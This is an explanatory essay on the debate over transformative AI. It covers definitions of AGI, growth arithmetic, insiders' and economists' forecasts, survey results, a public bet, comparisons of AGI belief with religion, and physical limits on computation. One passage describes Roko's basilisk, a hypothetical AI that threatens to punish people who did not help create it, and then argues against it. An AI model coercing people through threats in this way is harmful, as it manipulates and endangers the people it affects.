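# Economic and Physical Limits on Transformative AI: The Arguments and the Replies

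## What the dispute is about

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many of the people who build AI expect it within a decade or two, and some economists think growth theory supports this forecast. Critics answer that such forecasts leave out physical and economic limits: what computation costs, what people can build, which work machines can take over, who will pay, and how fast organisations change. A few critics also compare the belief to a religion. Defenders usually reply that most of the limits are far from being reached, or slow the change without preventing it.

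People on each side disagree among themselves. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical paper on the debate, describes believers who share the conviction that the decisive technology is approaching but openly disagree about when it will arrive, by what route, and whether it will be a blessing or a curse. The economists also disagree with one another. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which reviews the growth models, concludes that the predicted path of output depends radically on the models' assumptions.

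### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Definitions vary, and forecasts vary with them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists definitions that range from doing "most economically valuable work" to matching the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. It also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two phrases that many readers would take to mean the same thing. The review adds that wording doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because people in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

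Some definitions of AGI also include physical work. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, insists that AGI must be able to do everything humans can, including physical work. A robot's clumsiness is evidence against AGI under this definition but irrelevant under a purely intellectual one.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, regardless of how the machine works. A model that qualifies as AGI could sit unused in a laboratory and so not be transformative. Usage of this term also varies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reserves it for AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans, which is a stricter test than most definitions of AGI.

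Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Explosive growth means growth of world output of about 30% a year, ten times the modern rate. Double-digit growth means growth of 10% a year or more in a rich economy. The definition excludes poorer countries because they can grow by copying richer ones, which an economy already at the frontier cannot do. Poorer countries have grown that fast many times while catching up, as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu points out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*.

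### What AI can do in December 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. In software, the best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that gives AI models tasks people have also done and rates each task by how long a person needed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the length of task that models can complete rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours. A few months later Claude Mythos Preview finished some tasks of roughly 16 hours, or two working days. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,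 2026), finds that the abilities useful for AI research are still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

AI performance lags on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, the two best models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models a few weeks later, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that usage data from inside OpenAI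 and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in practice than the benchmarks suggest.

There is a real gap between how AI performs on tests and how it performs in the workplace. But few critics now rely on the claim that AI cannot do hard intellectual work, and the dispute has moved to what limits a capable model's effect on the world.

### Four claims that people run together

A forecast of transformation usually makes four claims: that AI will become very capable, that using it will earn more than it costs, that people and organisations will deploy it quickly, and that it will transform the economy or endanger people.

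Each can fail while the others hold. A model might prove a theorem that nobody would pay to have proved. A model might also be well worth its price, yet customers could take years to adopt it. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published by Faster, Please!, contrasts the 16-hour result with American companies' reluctance to hand work over. And a small industry can adopt a technology completely without changing the economy much.

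Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products, and when it measurably affects society. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effect on the economy. A prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

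Sarma and colleagues note that an AI system well short of AGI could pose serious risks in cybersecurity or biological research before anyone deploys it widely. That companies will be slow to adopt AI is therefore a good argument against a sudden boom, but a much weaker one against a catastrophe.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) accept the claim about capability but doubt most of what people infer from it. They call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think the explosion in capabilities is already happening. However, they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because it requires five assumptions to hold together, including fast automation across the whole economy and enough buyers for the output. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, compared with about 2% today, and call even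 that massive. Their position doesn't imply that AI is safe, since they list AI-driven cyberattacks among the things that could hold growth down.

In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The rise counts from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%, so a person could sensibly take that side while thinking the growth probably won't happen. The bet therefore separates people who think such growth is unlikely from people who think it is very unlikely, which is often where the two sides differ.

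The economics team at Anthropic also treats capability and adoption as separate assumptions. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes the team's three scenarios, which Anthropic does not offer as predictions. In the "modest" scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did, and US output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. In the "substantial" one, AI can do half of all knowledge work, but companies do not use it for everything it can do, and output is 8.3% higher. In the "extreme" one, nearly all knowledge work is automated, AI repeatedly improves itself, and businesses adopt it rapidly. Output is then 32.4% higher, and annual growth reaches 15%.

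### The arithmetic of growth

If output grows at a rate *g* each year, it compounds to (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting level after *T* years and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 15 years | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,620 |

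Moll and Imas advise people to decide how much richer they expect to be in 15 years, then work out the annual growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a lot, and it takes growth of 4.7% a year, while becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. They suspect that most people who start this way will predict much lower growth than people who guess the rate directly.

If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same income by the same date. For example, if income grows by 2% a year for five years, it must then grow by 6.1% a year for the next ten to double by year 15. To increase tenfold by then, it must grow by almost 25% a year over those ten years.

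The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely*, says that ten years of 20% growth would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the twentieth century's pace of 2%. Ordinary growth would also produce a much larger economy, but later. *The limits to explosive growth*, a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, cites the historian Ian Morris, who observes that another century of 3.5% annual growth would make the world economy about 30 times larger, and that the resources now in use could not support it. Anyone who argues that the economy cannot become that large is therefore also disputing the ordinary forecast, unless they say when the limit would arrive.

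Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a level effect, which is a one-time rise in how much an economy produces, and a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in how fast its output grows. Axios' *What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation* (2023) gives a simple example of a level effect. If AI makes all cognitive work 30% more productive, and cognitive work is 60% of labour, productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1.7 percentage points to growth each year. In the eleventh year growth falls back to its old rate, but the economy stays 18% larger than it would have been.

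A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If AI permanently lifted growth from 2% to 3%, the economy would pass that 18% gain after about 17 years, and after a century it would be more than two and a half times as large as without AI. For growth to rise permanently, AI has to keep generating further improvements, for instance by speeding up research, rather than only make today's tasks cheaper.

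Critics tend to treat AI's effect as a one-time rise in the level of output. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an Oxford researcher's column in The Korea Times, calculates that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, total output would rise by only 20%. The arithmetic is right if nothing else changes, but it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention, where the defenders place most of their hopes. It also doesn't specify how quickly the gain would arrive. Spread over ten years, a 20% gain would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth. If the whole gain arrived within twelve months, MacAskill would win his bet, but growth could return to normal the following year.

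### Limits that forbid, cap or delay

People use the word "limit" for obstacles that make an outcome impossible, obstacles that cap its size, and obstacles that only delay it.

Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, argues that AGI will not happen because computation is physical and steady progress demands exponentially growing resources. Arguing that AGI is impossible is the most ambitious position a critic can take, since the argument has to rule out every route to AGI, including routes nobody has tried. Dan Fu of Together AI replied in the podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* that developers leave much of the computing power of existing chips unused and that current models lag behind the hardware already available.

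Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI-driven growth has limits because the tasks technologies cannot do matter more as those technologies improve. In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, he gives the example that even if every car drove itself, congestion would still limit how fast anyone could cross town. Jones was reviewing the work of Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy drew attention to explosive growth by suggesting that economic growth could reach 30% a year before the end of the century. Davidson accepts that bottlenecks will eventually slow growth, but expects a period of explosive growth first.

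If there is a cap, the question is how much the economy can grow before reaching it. Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, whose 2023 review Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* summarises, accept that resource constraints must bind eventually and ask whether they will bind soon enough to matter. They estimate that energy use could grow a thousandfold. If energy use rose in step with output, it would reach that limit in about 350 years at 2% annual growth and in 26 years at 30%. Critics can fairly say that explosive growth would hit the limit within a generation, and defenders can fairly reply that the economy would by then be a thousand times larger.

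Daron Acemoglu of MIT, one of the most prominent sceptical economists, stresses delay. In the Kent Clark Center's poll of economists, *AI and growth*, he grants that future AI could be much more capable than today's, but says that useful applications take time to perfect and that complex organisations need more time to adopt them. Erdil and Besiroglu see regulation as another likely source of delay, but think it is unlikely to stop AI's effects for good.

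Delay can settle an argument about growth rates. A tenfold rise in output over 15 years requires growth of 16.6% a year, while the same rise over 50 years requires 4.7%, which is Moll and Imas's baseline. Delay matters far less to a forecast with a distant date. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by the end of this century at about even. Moll and Imas confine their claim to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so both pairs could turn out to be right.

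## What AGI advocates forecast, and whether it is a promise of reward and punishment

MacAskill needs only one year of 15% growth to win the bet. Some of the people who build AI expect growth like that for years, and critics are often thinking of them when they compare belief in AGI to a religion.

### The advocates' numbers

According to Moll and Imas, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay "Situational Awareness" that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond", which is explosive growth. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice.

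Moll and Imas read Douglas as predicting growth of 100% a year, but the words they quote don't specify how long each doubling would take. Two doublings in a decade would require growth of 15% a year, the top of Amodei's range, while ten would make the economy about a thousand times larger.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Output after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, lower figure | 10% | 2.6 |
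| Amodei, higher figure | 15% | 4.0 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 13.8 |
| Douglas, if output doubles twice in the decade | 15% | 4 |
| Douglas, if output doubles every year | 100% | 1,024 |

Most of these advocates hedge their forecasts. e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má zatím daleko*, a Czech article on AI and ageing economies, quotes Amodei as saying that there is no scientific way to calculate whether growth would be 5%, 10% or 15%, because nothing like it has happened before. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) says that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials in October 2026 that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, almost 50% above today's level. He admitted that this sounds "very outlandish". His figure comes from Anthropic's "extreme" scenario, which is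 not a prediction.

Musk's guess for the near future is much lower. The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reports that in September 2026 he guessed AI would roughly double American growth in the coming year, from 2% to 4%, "maybe even more". That is close to the baseline of the sceptics Moll and Imas, and the two sides differ much more about the 2030s than about 2027.

### Why published forecasts differ so much

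Moll and Imas say that predictions of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders, and they cite a compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham. Its extended version, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), covers banks, international bodies and academic economists, most of whom expect far less. Twelve of its 14 forecasts put AI's contribution between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year. The other two are for economic growth of 18% and 30% a year. Small differences among the twelve mean little, because some are forecasts of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) and others are forecasts of total output.

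The forecasts differ mainly because forecasters assume AI will take over different amounts of work. Acemoglu, who gives the lowest figure, assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5 points a year, roughly the boost that followed the electric motor and the personal computer. The 18% figure comes from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who assume that AI automates all work within 20 years. Korinek also co-wrote the forecast of 2.8 points, which applies the same views about economics to different assumptions about AI.

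The highest figure, 30% a year by 2035, comes from GATE, a model built by researchers at Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said that he does not personally predict growth of 30% a year in the United States over the next ten years. He thinks such growth would take longer and points out that the model may be wrong, so a critic who quotes the 30% as an article of faith is not describing what Erdil believes.

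These differences compound quickly. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest published forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, more than ten years of current world output.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

Famous forecasters may be unusual. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider group between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (people who work at AI companies or on AI policy), 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

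The researchers described three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can review research literature as well as a good PhD student, and it can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
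- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shrinks years of research into months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. The researchers also reminded respondents that adoption might lag behind ability. The rapid scenario is demanding because it includes physical work.

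Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance on average, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%. Respondents then forecast economic growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming the rapid scenario came true. The table gives their median forecasts of average annual growth over each five-year period.

| Group | 2025–29, all considered | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, all considered | 2045–49, rapid AI |
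|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median growth forecast comes near 10%, even assuming AI surpasses people at most tasks within four years. The AI specialists expect almost the same growth as the economists for this decade, so Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's views are not typical of the specialists in this sample. There is a good deal of uncertainty around the medians, however. For the late 2040s under rapid AI, the AI specialists' typical range ran from 2.3% to 9.3%, and some experts forecast growth well above 10%.

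Karger and colleagues also asked why forecasts differ. Cunningham argues that people mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues find the opposite for long-run outcomes, where experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. A rough calculation with their figures shows how this can happen. If the economists expect 3.5% growth under rapid AI and 2.5% overall, they must expect about 2.3% otherwise:

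0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × 2.3% ≈ 2.5%

Raising the chance of rapid AI from 14% to 50% lifts the overall growth forecast only to 2.9%. Keeping the chance at 14% but replacing the 3.5% growth forecast under rapid AI with Amodei's 15% lifts it to 4.1%. These figures are rough because they treat medians as averages. A person can therefore be quite sure that very capable AI is coming and still forecast ordinary growth.

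The survey has two main limitations. Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it, and the economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Adjusting for experience and region changed the results little, but Karger and colleagues couldn't adjust for whatever makes someone willing to spend a day thinking about AI. The survey closed in February 2026, before most of the year's advances in mathematics and software, and respondents might now give the rapid scenario a higher probability.

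### The comparison with religion and conspiracy theories

In one of the broadest attacks, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2025) argues that AGI began as a fringe idea and spread through conferences and influential figures. He thinks nobody can debunk the idea because it has no precise definition and believers keep changing the date they predict for its arrival. He sees magical thinking in it, a search for hidden truths, and a wish for transcendence like that found in religion. He also argues that it draws money and talent away from real problems, distorts the debate about real risks, and serves the financial interests of technology companies.

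The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the comparison earlier, in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. Some writers expect human minds to leave their bodies for a better, machine-made world, and Geraci likened this expectation to Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the age. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, extended the comparison to the whole technology industry in *Tech Agnostic* (2024).

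Heaven is largely right about definitions. AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for two similar-sounding milestones, and a believer can always say that real AGI is still to come. But many narrower forecasts are easy to check. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Mathematicians can check a proof without agreeing on what AGI means.

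MacAskill and his two partners could also lose their bet on growth. He staked $10,000 and they staked $25,000 each, all of which they lose if the growth doesn't come in time. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who is known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit", would side with Moll, but he writes in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he thinks both sides mean what they say. Losing the bet would not refute AGI, and MacAskill's side could still claim that the chance of such growth had been better than 20%. Heaven's complaint is therefore stronger against the general idea of AGI than against forecasts with a number and a date.

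In *AGI Is Sacred*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson explains how an ordinary forecast might turn into something like a faith. He argues that people treat some things as sacred and imagine them as purer, more unified and more lasting than anything else. Ancient peoples had many gods with various strengths and weaknesses, but Christians came to worship a single God who was perfect in every way. Hanson thinks the deeds Christians attributed to God fell well short of supporting that perfection, and that people have idealized AI in the same way by imagining AGI.

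Hanson lists 13 assumptions that he often encounters in discussions of AI risk. People assume that there will be a single kind of AGI, at least as good as humans at everything. They assume that it will have no internal conflicts, although every large organisation has them, and will never decay, although programmers eventually have to replace nearly all large software systems. They also assume that it can rewrite itself without limit, keep its values fixed forever, persuade anyone of anything, and emerge suddenly from much weaker systems. Hanson instead expects many specialised AI systems, owned by competing organisations, that rise and become obsolete as products do now.

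A reader can test each assumption on the list separately. Hanson's argument about the sacred gives a reason to suspect them, but the evidence about software decay would count against one of them even if nobody thought of AGI as sacred. Growth forecasts also depend on very few of these assumptions. Korinek and Suh's result requires machines to take over tasks, but it is the same whether one AI does all the tasks or ten thousand do. Hanson himself rejects the godlike machine but says his messier future would probably bring faster growth, with "perhaps very large" increases.

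### Counting failed prophecies

Another argument is based on how often similar predictions have come true, not on what AGI resembles. For thousands of years, people have predicted that an immensely powerful being will soon arrive, and that humanity will enter paradise if it prepares properly and perish if it doesn't. Every such prediction whose date has passed has been wrong, so a person who hears a new one should start by assuming that it will be wrong too.

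A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a probability. If *s* of *n* past predictions came true, the chance that the next one will is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With 200 failures and no successes, that gives 1/202, or about 0.5%. (The number 200 is only an illustration, since nobody has an agreed list.)

Defenders dispute what belongs on the list. They say that warnings about AI have as much in common with other warnings of sudden upheaval as with those on the list. Some of these other warnings were right, such as a physicist's in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming, or a doctor's in January 2020 that a new virus could kill millions. An Aztec official in 1519 might have dismissed reports of powerful strangers on the coast because priests had so often been wrong about the end of the world, but the strangers destroyed his civilisation within a few years.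 If five successes join the 200 failures, Laplace's rule gives 6/207, or 2.9%, almost six times the figure without them.

Critics can object that these examples were chosen in hindsight. People remember the physicist and the doctor because they were right, but a fair list would also include the many forgotten experts who warned of technological disasters that never came. This is a good objection, and it means neither side can take the right starting probability from history alone.

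The starting probability should also change with evidence about AI. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the prediction is true than if it is false. Suppose that recent progress in AI is 20 times more likely if the prediction is true. A starting probability of 0.5% then rises to 9%, and one of 2.9% rises to 37%. People who disagree about the list will still disagree after seeing the same evidence, but they should all take the prediction far more seriously than before.

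The failure of past predictions of extinction is weaker evidence against extinction than it looks. If one had come true, nobody would be alive to count it, so every surviving civilisation will find that all such predictions have failed. The record of failure is still good evidence against promises of paradise, since people would have noticed if one had come true.

Some people who work on AI safety admit that their beliefs look odd to outsiders but say their community reasons more carefully than most, because it invites criticism and tracks the accuracy of its predictions. That may be true, though a confident religious movement could say the same about itself. Outsiders have better reason to examine the predictions than to rely on the community's opinion of its own methods.

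### Who would be rewarded, and for what

In many religious accounts of a last judgment, people are rewarded or punished for what they believed, whom they served or how they lived. Defenders of AGI forecasts reply that most advocates predict nothing of the kind. They argue that religious reward and punishment depend on belief or merit, while the effects of AI would not, and that these effects would come about through ordinary causes.

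The first premise is true of the accounts critics usually have in mind, but not of all religion. Some Christians believe God will save everyone. Others believe God chose whom to save before they had done anything to deserve it. A belief can therefore be religious without promising a reward for merit, and the reply answers only critics who say AGI advocates make such a promise.

One way to test the second premise is to compare two people who own the same things, live in the same place and act the same way, except that one believes in AGI and the other dismisses it. If a forecast implies the same future for both, it is not a promise to reward belief. An AI that caused human extinction would kill both, a cure for cancer would treat both, and cheaper legal advice would help both equally.

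The benefits could still be very unequal. Cunningham notes that in Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario, wages fall by about 85% while output rises sharply, so owners of capital do well at a time when workers do badly. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect the richest tenth of American households to hold 80% of the nation's wealth by 2050 if AI advances rapidly, up from 71% in 2023. But these forecasts divide people by what they own, not by whether they believe in AGI. A sceptic whose pension fund holds shares in AI companies would gain as much as a believer with the same fund, while a believer with no savings would gain nothing from those shares.

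People who believe the AGI forecast can benefit from their belief indirectly, because they are more likely to buy shares in AI companies or work for them. The same was true of people who believed in railways. Investors can profit from being right about almost anything, and this doesn't make their forecast a doctrine of salvation.

The forecasters do point to ordinary causes, as the third premise says. Acemoglu multiplies shares of tasks by cost savings, and Korinek and Suh assume that machines replace scarce workers. Any of these steps could be mistaken, but readers can identify which one, and nobody in these accounts judges people. The premise holds less well for vague talk of a "singularity", which may refer to a definite process or only to a feeling that everything will change.

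### Hard cases

The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes closest to promising salvation. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast that machine intelligence would transform human life by 2045, and he expects medicine to improve so fast that people who survive long enough can go on living indefinitely. Victory over death is also the central promise of several religions, but Kurzweil does not forecast a reward for belief or a punishment for doubt. A believer may exercise and eat carefully in order to live until the treatments arrive, but a sceptic who did the same for other reasons would have the same chance of receiving them.

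Roko's basilisk is an exception. In 2010 a user named Roko suggested on the internet forum LessWrong that a future AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped create it. Fear of this punishment was supposed to make them help. People who had never heard of the idea would be safe. A person's fate would depend on knowledge and loyalty, much as it does in some religious accounts of hell.

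But the argument is weak. Once the AI exists, nothing it does can change how much people helped in the past, so punishing them would use up resources and gain nothing. The threat works only if people can predict that the AI will carry it out anyway, and if the AI has some reason to be the sort of agent that does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years, but he has since denied that he did so because he thought the argument was correct. The basilisk shows that someone could build a doctrine of reward and punishment out of ideas about AI, but not that many people hold such a doctrine.

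Executives who promise abundance are harder to classify. Clark told the finance officials in October that faster progress would bring "great wealth and potentially great peril", and he called for "unusual and serious rules". He makes the outcome depend on what people do, which sounds like a prophet telling a city to repent. An outcome that everyone shares can still be a judgment, as in the Book of Jonah, where God spares all of Nineveh when its people repent.

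Nineveh was spared because its people's repentance changed God's mind. Rules for AI, if they helped, would do so by making dangerous accidents less likely, as a stronger dam makes a flood less likely. They would work even if the people who wrote them were selfish and insincere. AI executives have a financial interest in promising abundance, since investors who believe them will pay more for their companies' shares. That is a good reason to check their numbers, as it would be in any other industry.

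Warnings of extinction are the easiest case for the defenders. In most stories of the apocalypse a faithful few survive, but people who warn that AI could kill everyone expect that they would die too, despite having given the warning.

### Whether "most" is right

Defenders say that most advocates do not promise anyone reward or punishment. The prominent forecasts support this. Amodei, Aschenbrenner, Douglas and Clark describe what might happen to a whole economy, and none of the 14 forecasts in Cunningham's list includes a better fate for believers than for sceptics.

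That is not yet a measurement of what advocates believe. The main surveys that Sarma and colleagues review ask AI researchers for probabilities and dates. In one of them, the median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century", which is a large but secular claim. Karger and colleagues asked about growth, jobs, wealth and policy. The answers to these questions don't show whether a respondent privately thinks that supporters of AI will deserve a better future than its opponents. Sarma and colleagues also warn that such surveys may include too many optimists, and that different wordings produce very different answers.

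The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues' own summary of their survey, describes the written reasons given by the fifth of respondents who forecast the fastest growth to 2030. Some expected breakthroughs in science and technology to outweigh every obstacle. Others thought the world might change so much that American output would stop being a useful measure, because the economy had expanded into space or the United States no longer existed. These expectations are extraordinary, and a critic could fairly call some of them apocalyptic, but none of the reasons described concerns who deserves reward or punishment.

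"Most" is therefore a reasonable reading of advocates' public statements, but it is not a measured share. A survey could test the claim by asking advocates whether a believer and a sceptic in the same circumstances would fare differently.

### Hope and fear without a judge

Critics can fairly reply that people can believe something because they hope for it or fear it, whether or not they think anyone will get what they deserve. Someone who longs to escape death has a motive to believe Kurzweil, and that motive is just as strong if the treatments will be available to everyone. Fear can work the same way, since a frightening idea holds people's attention and makes them look for more evidence of the danger. The defenders' point about reward and punishment doesn't address Heaven's main complaints, which concern vague definitions, moving dates and a wish for transcendence.

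Believers may also receive rewards in the present. Hanson observes that many people regard influencing the arrival of AGI as the most praiseworthy thing anyone can do, and revere those who work on it. Admiration, jobs and a sense of purpose can keep a community together without any promise about the future. Sceptics can have such motives too, since an economist who has spent a career explaining why growth is slow has some reason to hope it stays slow.

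If forecasts of rapid growth were based mainly on hope, one would expect people inside the industry to forecast much faster growth than people outside it. The AI specialists in the survey gave the same median as the economists for this decade, but forecast faster growth for the 2040s under rapid AI (5.3% against 3.5%). That difference could reflect better knowledge or stronger hopes, and the survey can't separate the two. It also sampled ordinary staff and policy researchers, who may have less at stake than founders.

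The forecasts' resemblance to religion would count against them only if false forecasts resembled religion more often than true ones did. Any prediction of enormous change, correct or not, is likely to attract prophets, enthusiasts and frightened people. The resemblance is therefore a reason to ask for better evidence, but only a weak reason to change one's estimate once that evidence is available.

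The defenders' reply has the same limitation. Even if every advocate were modest, had no money at stake and promised nothing, output could grow by 30% a year only if people could build the chips, generate the electricity and find buyers for what the machines produced. Likewise, whether Dettmers's argument about the cost of computation is right doesn't depend on whether anyone has compared AGI to a god.

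## Physical limits on computation

Dettmers thinks that people who forecast AGI treat computation as an abstract idea, when it actually happens on chips that take up space and use energy. His essay of December 2025 makes an argument with five steps:

1. Useful computation requires moving data as well as doing arithmetic. As transistors shrink, arithmetic gets cheaper and moving data makes up more of the cost.
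2. Chip designers have kept raising performance with features that each help only once. They have now used these up, so chips will no longer improve much.
3. Linear progress needs exponential resources. Each further improvement of the same size takes several times the resources of the one before.
4. Better chips used to supply those resources at little extra cost. Without better chips, developers' costs will rise exponentially.
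5. Costs cannot rise exponentially for long, so scaling (improving models by training them with more compute) has one or perhaps two years left.

He concludes that AGI will not happen. He says a superintelligent AI could not solve the problem by improving itself, because it would face the same costs.

Even if all five steps are right, a limit on improvement rules out AGI only if AGI lies beyond that limit, and Dettmers never estimates how far away AGI is. He relies partly on his definition of AGI, which includes physical work, and he expects robots to learn too slowly to do most of that work. For purely intellectual AGI, the argument shows at most that developers have a short time left to reach it.

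### Why moving data is expensive

A chip does arithmetic in one place and stores numbers in another. Small memories called caches sit next to the arithmetic circuits, larger caches sit further away, and separate memory chips beside the processor hold most of a large model. Dettmers points out that large caches use the same technology as small ones but are slower because signals travel further. The Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from a separate memory chip took more than 100 times as much energy as multiplying two numbers.

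Slow memory can limit how fast a chip computes. Nvidia's H100, which many developers have used to train AI, can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but its memory delivers only about 1.7 trillion such numbers a second. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, the chip has to use each number it fetches about 590 times.

When a language model writes an answer for one person, the chip does about two operations per word with each of the model's stored numbers, a multiplication and an addition. It could do about 590 in the same time, so it uses about 0.3% of its capacity for arithmetic. If the model answers 100 people at once, the chip can use each number for all of them, and the share rises to about a third. Dettmers notes that companies therefore need many users to run a large model cheaply.

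The first step of his argument is sound, but he overstates how fast the cost of moving data rises with distance. He says it rises with the square of the distance, which is true of the delay in a plain wire. But designers place amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay rise roughly in proportion to distance.

### Gains that work only once

Using shorter numbers reduces the data a chip has to move. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. Language models still work well when their numbers are rounded to fit, because each answer depends on billions of numbers and many of the small errors cancel out. A model with 70 billion numbers fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the chip can fetch the whole model four times as fast, and it can usually do more arithmetic each second.

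Designers can't keep shortening numbers for long. They can halve the length of a 4-bit number only twice, and accuracy suffers well before it reaches a single bit. Dettmers, who has studied this question, says any further change will have to give up either memory or speed.

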